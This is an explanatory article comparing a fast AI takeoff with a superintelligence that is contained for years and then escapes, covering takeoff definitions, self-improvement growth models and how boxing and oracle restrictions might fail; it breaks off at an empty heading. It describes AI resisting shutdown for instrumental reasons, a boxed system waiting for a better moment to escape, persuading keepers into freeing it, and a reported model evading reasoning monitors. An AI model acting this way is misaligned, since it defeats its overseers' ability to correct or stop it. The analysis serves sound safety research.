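# Hard takeoff and the later escape of a contained superintelligence

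## The two scenarios and the order of events in each

A hard takeoff, or "foom", is a hypothetical scenario in which an artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence too fast for people to intervene. A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. A hard takeoff could lead to an AI takeover, in which people lose control of the world to a machine. A takeover could also happen if people build a superintelligence, confine it for some years, and then lose control of it. The last days of the two scenarios may look much alike, but the order and spacing of the earlier events differ, as two invented stories can show.

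In story A, a laboratory's system reaches human level on 1 March. It starts improving its own design, and each improved version makes the next improvement, a process called recursive self-improvement. By 4 March it is superintelligent and runs on machines outside the laboratory's control, and on 10 March it is in power.

In story B, a system reaches human level in 2030. Its developers keep it in a closed facility and continue to improve it, and in 2033 it becomes superintelligent. Nobody is sure of this until 2034, when the developers accept it based on their tests. They keep the system running under restrictions until 2036, when it escapes and takes over within a week.

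Story A follows the intelligence explosion thesis of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In the version that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites, a self-improving AI might grow quickly by human standards, so plans that rely on people reacting to it and restraining it would probably fail in the long run. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the parts of story B separately: superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt, and humanity might lose control of it in an arms race. The second could happen even if the first does.

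### Five dates and the intervals between them

Five dates are enough to describe either scenario. The system reaches human level at date H, becomes superintelligent at S, escapes at E and takes over at T. R is the date of recognition, when the system's keepers have good evidence that it is superintelligent and accept that evidence.

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Human level (H) | 1 March | 2030 |
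| Superintelligence (S) | 4 March | 2033 |
| Recognition (R) | not before escape | 2034 |
| Escape (E) | 4 March | 2036 |
| Takeover (T) | 10 March | within a week of escape |
| Length of the takeoff (S to H, in reverse: S − H) | 3 days | about 3 years |
| Contained period (E − S) | zero | about 3 years |
| Part of it in which the keepers knew (E − R) | zero | about 2 years |
| Escape to takeover (T − E) | 6 days | 7 days at most |

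The takeovers in the two stories are equally fast, but the takeoff lasts three days in Story A and three years in Story B, about 365 times as long. Story A takes nine days from human level to takeover. Story B takes about six years, and the takeover occupies only the last third of one percent of that time. Someone who saw only the events from the day of the escape onward could not tell from their speed which story it was.

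In story B, the developers had a contained superintelligence for about a year (R − S) before they recognized it as one. During that year, they made decisions about guarding the system, involving a government and keeping it running with a mistaken idea of what it was. For the next two years they knew what it was, and could have added guards, called in a government or switched it off with that knowledge.

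H and S depend on what the system can do, whether or not anyone has measured it. R depends on people recognizing what the system can do, so a test result that nobody reads does not count, and neither does a lucky guess. The order of the dates can also vary. A human-level system might escape first and become superintelligent outside, in which case the contained period is zero, and recognition might come after the escape or never. These mixed cases need to be classified separately.

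### Human level and superintelligence

Human-level AI is about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks, though published definitions differ in how much they require. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The expert surveys it reviews ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which has to outperform people at every task. In the latest large survey it cites, the median estimate was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines.

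The measured length of a takeoff also depends on the threshold that marks its start. Suppose the system in story B could do most jobs in 2030 but could not beat people at every task until the end of 2032. Its takeoff would last about three years counted from the first threshold, but a year or less counted from the second. Any claim about a takeoff's speed therefore needs a stated starting point.

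The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the standard definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually every domain of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain.

A system can meet this definition without being a match for all of humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the speed of takeoff, describes a curve on which machine intelligence passes human level, later equals the whole of human civilisation, and then reaches "strong superintelligence". A system that outdoes the best physicist at physics and the best lawyer at law may still be weaker than the states and companies that employ thousands of such people. This gap helps make story B conceivable, because for a time the keepers may hold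 a machine that is cleverer than any of them but still depends on them for electricity and hardware. On Bostrom's scale, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Story A is fast, and story B is moderate rather than slow, despite its delay.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the reposted text of a survey first published in 2016, asked several groups of experts about this interval. They estimated how likely machines would be to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human-level intelligence, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Two groups that the survey classes as theoretical gave higher figures for both periods than two that it classes as technical. The answers are old, and they bear only loosely on story A, because "within two years" includes both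 three days and eighteen months.

### Containment and escape

Containment means restrictions on a system's access to the world that keep it from gaining power over people. Boxing is the strict form, in which the system has few or no outside connections. For example, it might run on an isolated computer while a handful of operators read its answers on a screen. Looser forms let the system use some tools and networks while operators monitor what it does with them. A rule against rude replies is not containment, because it doesn't affect whether the system can gain power.

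A system escapes when it, or a working copy of it, acts outside its restrictions without permission and its operators cannot easily regain control of it. An agent has broken its restrictions but not escaped if it sends a forbidden message and the operators shut it down a minute later. If a copy starts up on rented servers that the operators cannot find, the system has escaped even though the original is still in the facility. The escape then dates from the day the copy began to act on its own. The operators may learn of it much later, and counting from the day they found out would make the takeover look quicker than it was.

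### Decisive strategic advantage and takeover

To dominate the world completely, an escaped system would still need a large enough lead in technology and other resources, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, points out that this advantage depends on the agent's situation. A technology that could have dominated the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, since it may require safety from every present and future attack. A machine that wiped out humanity and itself at the same time would cause a catastrophe without having a decisive strategic advantage.

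People disagree about whether history offers an example. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which Cortés and Pizarro each set out with a few hundred men. Others replied that epidemics were responsible for much of the Spaniards' success and that local rebels joined them in large numbers. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have such help too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and be in charge by the end. If he is right, the escaped system need not be stronger than humanity by itself, because its advantage includes any allies it can recruit. The first reader also suggested the American atomic monopoly just after 1945. KatjaGrace found that plausible for the United States, which was a large fraction of the world, but thought a small group would have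 had a hard time doing the same.

Takeover means using such an advantage to end effective human control. It goes further than influence, manipulation or a large share of the economy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, who uses "defeat" in a similar sense, to mean that "we could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained".

### Why a system might resist its keepers

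The usual reason for expecting a system to resist its keepers, even if it does not hate them, is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show tendencies such as self-improvement unless something explicitly counteracts them. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot whose only goal is to win games against good players. It has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then win no more games. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, added that an agent has reason to protect its present goals from alteration, because a later self with other goals would not work for them. Keepers who can shut a system down or retrain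 it threaten both its survival and its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents do not necessarily pursue whatever would be useful to them. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he values other things as well. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that neither the leading informal argument nor the best-known theorems establish this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a weaker thesis. He models an agent whose goals are drawn at random and shows that, on some definitions of power, it is more likely to choose the more powerful of two positions. But many pairs of positions cannot be ranked by power, and the thesis makes no prediction about those. It is most predictive for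 an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. A superintelligence with a way out of its confinement comes much closer to that description than a human-level system surrounded by equals, so the argument is strongest late in story B and weakest at the start of either story. Even late in story B, it shows only that resistance would serve most goals, and Tarsney leaves open whether real systems will have goals anything like randomly drawn ones.

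### Two questions

Whether a case counts as a hard takeoff depends on which interval is measured. If it is the time from human level to superintelligence, only story A is a hard takeoff, however abruptly story B ends, but both qualify if it is the time from escape to takeover. Definitions also differ on when takeoff ends. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, defines takeoff as lasting until the AI is also capable enough to control the fate of civilisation, which in story B could be 2033 or much later.

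Developers can date an escape from server logs, at least in principle. To date recognition, an investigator would need to know what the tests showed, whether the system had performed at its full ability in them, who saw the results and what those people concluded. If the developers in story B had only a suspicion in 2034, and the escape gave them their first good evidence, the time in which they knew before the escape would drop from two years to nothing, although the takeoff would still have taken three years.

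## What makes a takeoff hard

People who write about AI use several tests for whether a takeoff is hard, and these can give different results for the same events. Suppose the rise in story A, from 1 to 4 March, happened inside the closed facility in story B, and the system escaped three years later. The rise would count as a hard takeoff by some tests but not clearly by others.

### Four tests

According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Yudkowsky calls a takeoff hard when a single intelligence quickly becomes so competent that the rest of the world can no longer control it. He contrasted this with a future in which a population of AIs develops together. He proposed recursive self-improvement as the cause, though he later suggested that a hard takeoff could happen without it.

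The boxed rise may not pass this test. The keepers held the system for three years, which suggests that it had not outgrown the world's ability to control it. But perhaps the system could have left on 5 March and was waiting for a better moment. In that case it was already beyond its keepers' control, and the three years are no evidence otherwise. An investigator would have to know how good the containment was, as well as how fast the system grew, to apply the test.

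Bostrom classifies a takeoff only by how long it takes. Three days is fast on his scale whether or not the system is contained, so the boxed system went through a hard takeoff. However, he counts the takeoff as complete only when the system reaches strong superintelligence, with abilities well beyond those of all humanity combined. If the system outdid every individual expert on 4 March but took another year to outdo humanity as a whole, its takeoff lasted a year and was only moderate.

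The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff speed by the growth of world economic output. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval.

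Christiano's test does not classify the boxed rise in March, because a system in a sealed room produces nothing that anyone can buy. If the system escapes three years later and world output then doubles within a year, without first doubling over a four-year period, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's definition. Story B would also count as fast if output followed the same path, although its system took three years to get from human level to superintelligence. If the escape wrecks the economy and output never doubles in a year, the definition does not determine whether the takeoff was fast.

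*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that people hear "slow" as "taking longer", when a smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date. In a smooth takeoff, AI helps with AI research throughout, so each year's gains feed into the next year's, whereas in a sharp one nobody makes serious use of AI in AI research until near the end. One commenter would rather argue about whether the takeoff happens in a single company or country or across many, which is the part of Yudkowsky's definition that isn't about time.

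Kovařík, in *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, proposes counting the useful safety work that people can do between human-level AI and superintelligence. He imagines a human-level AI made up of simulated people who have kept their good intentions. They might do enough work in a few days for humanity to stay in full control, even if the takeoff was very fast in calendar time. He suggests measuring the work roughly by the number of AI safety papers published in the interval, or by the economic output that humans produce in it. One reader objected that nobody knows how much work would be enough, so counting it can't show whether a takeoff was too fast.

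The contained system's rise to superintelligence allows only three days of safety work, so it is a hard takeoff by this test too. But Kovařík stops counting when the system becomes superintelligent, which leaves out the three years in which researchers could have studied it in containment. If the purpose is to learn how much people could influence the outcome, those years should be included.

People disagree about takeoff partly because they confuse its speed, the rate at which the system's intelligence changes, with the rate at which the world around it changes. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, attributes this confusion to the phrase "intelligence explosion", which brings to mind sudden destruction. In the contained takeoff, the system's intelligence changes in three days, while the world stays the same for three years.

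Sarma also argues that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more insight and precision. He makes this claim only for systems whose goals match human values, so it is no reason to worry less about a system that is trying to escape. His point about what "speed" refers to does not depend on that assumption. The boxed system went through a hard takeoff, judged by how fast its intelligence changed, and escaped late.

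### Effort and difficulty

Whether a takeoff would take days or decades depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

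Let I stand for the system's intelligence, with I = 1 at human level. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the numbers here show only the shape of the growth. While people do all the work, their effort does not depend on I. If recalcitrance is also constant, the system gains the same amount every month. If it starts at 1 and gains 0.1 a month, it reaches 2 after ten months and 3 after twenty.

The shape changes once the system does most of the work of improving itself, a point that Bostrom calls the crossover. A system twice as intelligent now supplies twice as much effort. If recalcitrance stays constant at 10, the equation is

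dI/dt = I / 10

where dI/dt means the speed at which I grows. Dividing both sides by I gives a growth rate of one tenth per month, whatever the size of I. This is exponential growth, with the solution I = e^(t/10), and the system doubles every 6.9 months for as long as recalcitrance stays the same.

Now suppose that a more intelligent system is also easier to improve, so that recalcitrance falls to 10/I. The equation becomes

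dI/dt = I² / 10

and its solution is I = 1 / (1 − t/10). The system reaches 2 after five months, 4 after another two and a half, and 8 after another month and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten months. Mathematicians call this a blow-up in finite time.

| Level reached | People do the work, recalcitrance constant | System does the work, recalcitrance constant | System does the work, recalcitrance falls |
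|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 months | 6.9 months | 5 months |
| 4 | 30 months | 13.9 months | 7.5 months |
| 8 | 70 months | 20.8 months | 8.75 months |
| 16 | 150 months | 27.7 months | 9.4 months |
| 1,000 | 9,990 months | 69 months | 9.99 months |

After six months the three systems are at 1.6, 1.8 and 2.5. Someone with only rough measurements could easily mistake one for another, although the third will grow past every finite number within four more months. It doubles from 500 to 1,000 in about seven hours.

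No real system becomes infinitely intelligent, so some limit must set in before the ten months are up. A blow-up also doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. If recalcitrance fell by only 7% with each doubling of intelligence, the equation would still blow up, but after about 100 months. If recalcitrance rises at all, each doubling takes longer than the last. When it rises with the square of intelligence, the first doubling takes 15 months and the next takes 60.

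Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, classifies the ways an AI's self-improvement could go using k, a number from nuclear engineering. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For AI, Yudkowsky calls a k below 1 an "intelligence fizzle". For example, an AI that puts in w units of work might improve by only the logarithm of w. With 1,000 units of work, it would gain 6.908 units. Reinvesting those would raise the gain only to 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing. A k just above 1 would give steady growth like that of the world economy, and a k far above 1 would give an explosion.

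The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, shows why the length of each round matters as well as k. Its k was 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes, so Enrico Fermi could watch the level climb for 28 minutes before shutting the reactor down. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products, and without them k would have been below 1. Yudkowsky notes that if the neutrons released immediately had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as quickly.

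AI research has fast and slow rounds too. A system can change its own code on the computers it already has, but building new chip factories takes years. The intelligence explosion Yudkowsky describes needs large returns from the fast rounds. He offers the reactor only as an illustration, and he points out that an AI, unlike uranium, could act against the controls meant to contain it.

### Returns to research

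Bostrom gave no measured values for his fraction. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published two studies that tried to supply some. Both cover the case where AI can do all the work of AI researchers, the stock of computers stays the same and only software improves. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, argues that progress could then accelerate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, estimates by how much.

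The central number is r, the return to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when researchers double their cumulative effort. Software counts as doubling when the same computers can run twice as many copies of the AI, or when the AI improves in some other way that is equally useful for research.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Suppose software has just doubled, so twice as many AI researchers are at work. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much effort, and the larger workforce supplies it in the same time as before. If r is 2, the next doubling needs only 1.41 times as much effort and takes 71% as long. If r is one half, it needs four times as much effort and takes twice as long, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing.

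Davidson and Houlden soften these effects because researchers working at the same time get in one another's way, and because some progress depends on experiments rather than thought. In their formula, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p accounts for both factors. Their central assumptions put p at 0.3 and their median estimate of r is 1.2, so each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last.

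Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r starts from computer vision, where, according to the research group Epoch AI, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because efficient training also yields more capable models, and then to 4 to count improvements that developers make after the main training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments does not grow in their scenario, and to 1.7 because researchers lose the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware. Finally, they reduce it to 1.2 to allow for returns getting worse with time.

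Each of these steps is a judgement, and a moderate error in one of the larger ones would move r across the threshold. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and estimate a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates.

The result also depends on how much progress speeds up when the AI researchers start work, and on how far software can still improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that 30 AIs replace each human researcher and that each AI thinks 30 times as fast, which multiplies the labour by 900. Because of the bottlenecks, they expect software progress to speed up by a factor of only about 8, with a range from 2 to 32. They guess that training could become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before software reaches its limit. As software approaches that limit, r falls to zero.

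In their simulations, there is about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace happens within one year. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. The chance of ten years' progress is about 20% in one year and about 10% in four months. They do not expect thirty years' progress in a year unless researchers find a fundamentally new way to build AI.

Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump. Software has recently accounted for about half of AI progress, so making software progress eight times as fast gives four years' progress in a year, even without further acceleration. The later acceleration is weak and brief, because r starts at only 1.2 and falls below 1 when software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. Progress slows from then on. A takeoff could therefore be quick by historical standards without runaway growth.

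These figures give story A little support. Software currently doubles every three months. If the initial jump made this doubling 32 times as fast, and r were 3.6 and never fell, the formula with p at 0.3 would go to infinity after about three weeks, while story A allows three days. Davidson and Houlden also start from an AI workforce that is already much faster and more numerous than the people it replaces, so getting from human level to that point would take additional time. They do not model the discovery of a fundamentally new method, which story A probably requires.

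### Computing power as a brake

Davidson and Houlden's formula assumes that labour and computing power can substitute for each other to some degree, so that enough extra thinking always makes up for a shortage of experiments. This assumption favours acceleration. Many economists would doubt it, because a shortage of one input can limit output, as a single oven limits how much bread a kitchen can bake however many bakers it hires.

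Economists use a number, ρ, to express how easily one input can replace another. Davidson and Houlden's assumption corresponds to a ρ of zero. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits total output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the example of a ρ of −0.2, at which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30 at most. This limit is very sensitive to ρ. With equal weights on labour and computing power, it is 2 raised to the power −1/ρ, which is 32 when ρ is −0.2 but only 4 when ρ is −0.5.

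Nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from how AI companies' mix of researchers and computers changed with their relative prices, but the results were inconclusive. Computing power can also matter without setting a ceiling on progress. According to an automated summary, Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power about two thirds of the weight in AI research. Doubling the number of researchers is then worth only a third of a doubling of all inputs, which divides the effective return by about three and puts it below 1. The paper proposes running experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets.

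Eth and Davidson accept that experiments and training runs would slow progress. Training a new generation of AI can take months, and a fixed stock of computers can run only so many experiments at once. But they argue that better algorithms have in the past reduced the computation both require. If the AI researchers keep making training more efficient, each generation might take less time than the last on the same machines.

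In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert expects friction to keep AI progress closer to linear than exponential. He agrees that AI models will become central to their own development and that large, destabilising changes are coming within a few years. But he thinks that as a company puts more computers and AI agents to work on a problem, a larger share of their effort goes into repetition and waste. Near-linear progress would rule out story A but not story B, because the system in story B needs only steady improvement for three years.

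### One project against the world

These growth models could all describe either a single company or every company at once. Yudkowsky's test requires one system to far outpace the rest of the world, and the economist Robin Hanson has argued for years against that possibility. He has calculated that an economy run by software copies of human brains might double in size within months, but he finds a local explosion implausible, in which a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources becomes able to take over the world within weeks.

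Hanson's main question is how one project could innovate faster than everyone else combined. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but that helps the project's rivals almost as much as the project itself. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it would earn nothing from them to fund more research. Hanson also sees intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, each with its own well-tested methods. On that view, no single improvement would raise intelligence overall, so a small team would need separate advances in hundreds of kinds of learning.

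Yudkowsky replies that economic history is a poor guide because people could never use the wealth from farming, science and computers to give themselves larger brains, quicker neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so he argues that its growth should be much faster than human growth. He also sees evidence in evolution that gains in intelligence do not need exponentially growing effort, since the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that he has greatly simplified the history.

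Yudkowsky's reply is a stronger argument for speed than for one project getting ahead. If AIs can reinvest in themselves, the AIs of several companies can do so at the same time, so Hanson's question remains. But speed does make a given lead larger. At the recent pace, a three-month lead amounts to three months of progress. If the leading company makes ten years' progress in one year, it amounts to two and a half years. Whether that is enough depends on how long rivals take to start accelerating too, and on how much they can copy.

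Yudkowsky's AI might rewrite its own software, but it might also buy or steal time on far more computers. In Hanson's account, a project grows by selling what it makes and using what others have made. An AI in a sealed box can't trade or get more computers unless its keepers do it on its behalf. It can still improve its software on the machines in the room, which is the case Davidson and Houlden simulated. Their results therefore fit a boxed takeoff better than one in a company that keeps buying computers.

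### The evidence in late 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of the work on their successors. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Favaro and Clark describe how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to its Claude models. They reserve "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. They write that this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

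Others use the phrase much more loosely. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from an organisation that measures AI abilities, lists some writers who count any feedback from AI to AI research and others who require faster-than-exponential growth. To avoid this confusion, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks the narrower question of whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers, computing power and all other outside inputs stopped growing.

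Cunningham and colleagues' answer depends on whether the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. They set it at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much AI ability rises when algorithms improve. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and find that it rises by about 6.5 points when effective computing power grows 2.7-fold. The third is how much research effort rises with each point on the index. The product exceeds 1 if research effort rises by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, per point.

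Cunningham and colleagues make a rough check against this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain, so on these figures AI research was not accelerating under its own power.

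The fourfold figure comes from the engineers' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers gave a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be at most about 4% per point. But the threshold could also be too high. It relies on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the engineers' fourfold gain would exceed.

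The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, Claude models released in 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that its researchers found the help valuable, but heavy use is weaker evidence than a measured gain in results would be.

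Even an acceleration that sustains itself for a while might soon stop, because AI could quickly improve some parts of the process but not others. Suppose building a model has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one almost free. The total cost falls by almost half and then stays there, because the other step has not changed. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

They also think it plausible that AI will improve quickly at work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly elsewhere. An AI that was superhuman at designing algorithms but ordinary at persuasion or strategy would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so the takeoff would be incomplete even though the acceleration was self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues add that such a system might discover a much better way of learning and then catch up quickly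 in the other fields.

Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in a METR note that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They described their calibration as very loose and a first draft. Companies hold most of the data that would tighten it, such as how much they spend on running AI for research.

### Forecasts and the keepers' choices

Forecasts of the takeoff's length are hard to compare because they start and end at different points. *The AI explosion might never happen* summarises a 2023 model by Davidson, which estimates the time from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80% chance of between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Most definitions of a takeoff begin roughly where this period ends, so the forecast is more useful for estimating how much warning people would get than for estimating the length of the takeoff itself.

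*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped to write, begins later. In it, AI goes from matching the best programmers to being far better than any human AI researcher in eight months, and reaches superintelligence in every field five months after that. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this would be about ten years' progress in 13 months, and they put the chance of something faster at about 20%. This is still a moderate takeoff on Bostrom's scale, and it is more than a hundred times as long as the one in story A.

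In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible because an AI could build its successor alone and still take as long as people do.

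Davidson and Houlden's forecast also assumes that the developer never pauses to understand what its AI researchers have done, test whether a new version is safe or ask a lawyer. Keepers who held the system in a closed facility could insist on all of these. A month's review after every doubling of software would stretch ten doublings over at least ten months, however quickly the system could work. This would require that the keepers could tell when a doubling had happened and that the system could not continue without them.

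## What it takes to contain a superintelligence

In story B, the keepers have to stay in control of the system for three years after it becomes superintelligent. The system counts as successfully boxed only if the restrictions were in place before it became superintelligent, held for some stated time, and would have stopped any attempt to leave during that time.

The restrictions have to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because keepers who add them later cannot know what it has already done. A system that spends a week as a superintelligence on an ordinary company network might have copied itself elsewhere or altered the software that its keepers will later use to guard it. Any claim that a box can hold a superintelligence should also state for how long, since even a weak box can hold for a minute. Calendar time may understate the strain on a box. Davidson and Houlden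 assumed AI researchers that think 30 times as fast as people, and at that speed the three years in story B would give the system 90 years of thinking.

### Why a quiet box is weak evidence

Keepers cannot easily observe whether their restrictions work, because a strong box and a weak box look the same until something tests them. Suppose the keepers initially think their box is equally likely to be sound, so that no escape attempt would succeed, or faulty, so that any attempt would. They watch for three years and see no escape. If the system had a 90% chance of trying to leave each year, a faulty box would last three years only one time in a thousand, and the keepers can be 99.9% sure that theirs is sound. If the system had only a 10% chance of trying each year, a faulty box would last three years 73% of the time, and the keepers' confidence should rise only from 50% to 58%.

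The keepers don't know which probability applies, and the low one is plausible for a superintelligence. A failed attempt could lead them to switch it off, so it has a reason to wait if it expects a better chance later.

A failed escape attempt is better evidence that the box works than an absence of attempts, since it shows that the box stopped something. The keepers could also hire people to attack the box from inside, which would show how well it holds against people. Neither kind of evidence shows that the box would hold a superintelligence. The best evidence probably comes from how the box is built. A computer without network hardware cannot send messages over a network, whatever the AI running on it tries to do, though the keepers might still have overlooked some other way out.

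Good behaviour in tests has a similar weakness if the system can tell it is being tested. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI, in the safety report on its November 2026 models, found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that the newer model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. These models are not superintelligent, but anyone who judged a superintelligence by its behaviour under observation would face a worse version of the same problem.

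### Degrees of isolation

Most real restrictions fall well short of complete isolation. Loosening them makes the system more useful to its keepers but also gives it more means of escaping.

| Degree of isolation | What passes in and out | What the keepers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed off | Nothing while the system runs | Nothing while the system runs |
| Answering questions only | Questions and answers, through a few operators | Advice, designs and proofs |
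| Used inside a company | Staff requests, internal files, program code | Research and engineering work |
| Offered to selected customers | Requests and data from outside organisations too | Income and experience of wider use |

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2019 that if superintelligence were known to be ten years away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly limited answers. He also noted that an oracle would still have reasons to escape, because it could then acquire more computers and influence which questions people ask it.

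Keepers can severely limit how much information an oracle releases. An oracle that answers 100 yes-or-no questions a day releases 36,500 bits in a year, about as much information as 750 words of plain text. An operator reading full written answers takes in that much in a few minutes. As another precaution, Bostrom suggests building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. This would catch a lie told by only one oracle, but not a lie that they all had the same reason to tell.

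Boxing is one of four methods that Bostrom calls capability control. Keepers could also run the system on limited hardware or data, reward it for good work, or set tripwires that shut it down automatically when it becomes too dangerous. Limited hardware makes the system less useful, as isolation does. Rewards work only if the system trusts people to deliver them, and somebody has to work out in advance what danger would look like for tripwires to work. Bostrom recommends such measures only as a supplement to giving the system goals compatible with human survival.

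### The cost of a perfect box

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered creating advanced AI inside a simulated world, so that people could study it before it had any contact with the real one. For the simulation to be completely leakproof, no information could leave it. But then nobody outside could observe the systems in it, and there would be little point in creating them. Observing them lets information out, and that information can affect what the observer does next.

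The keepers in story B recognize what the system is in 2034. Chalmers's argument implies that they could not have done so if they had sealed it off completely. Any version of the story in which the keepers know what they have must therefore give the box some opening, such as a channel for test questions and answers, and explain why the system could not escape through it for three years.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that a superintelligence could be contained. In 1993 he asked his readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, given some years of his own time, could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set him free. At that ratio, an hour for the masters is 114 years for the prisoner. The argument depends on the masters acting on the advice, so it doesn't apply to a sealed box.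 It also assumes that some piece of advice would be both persuasive and sufficient for escape, which speed alone doesn't guarantee.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

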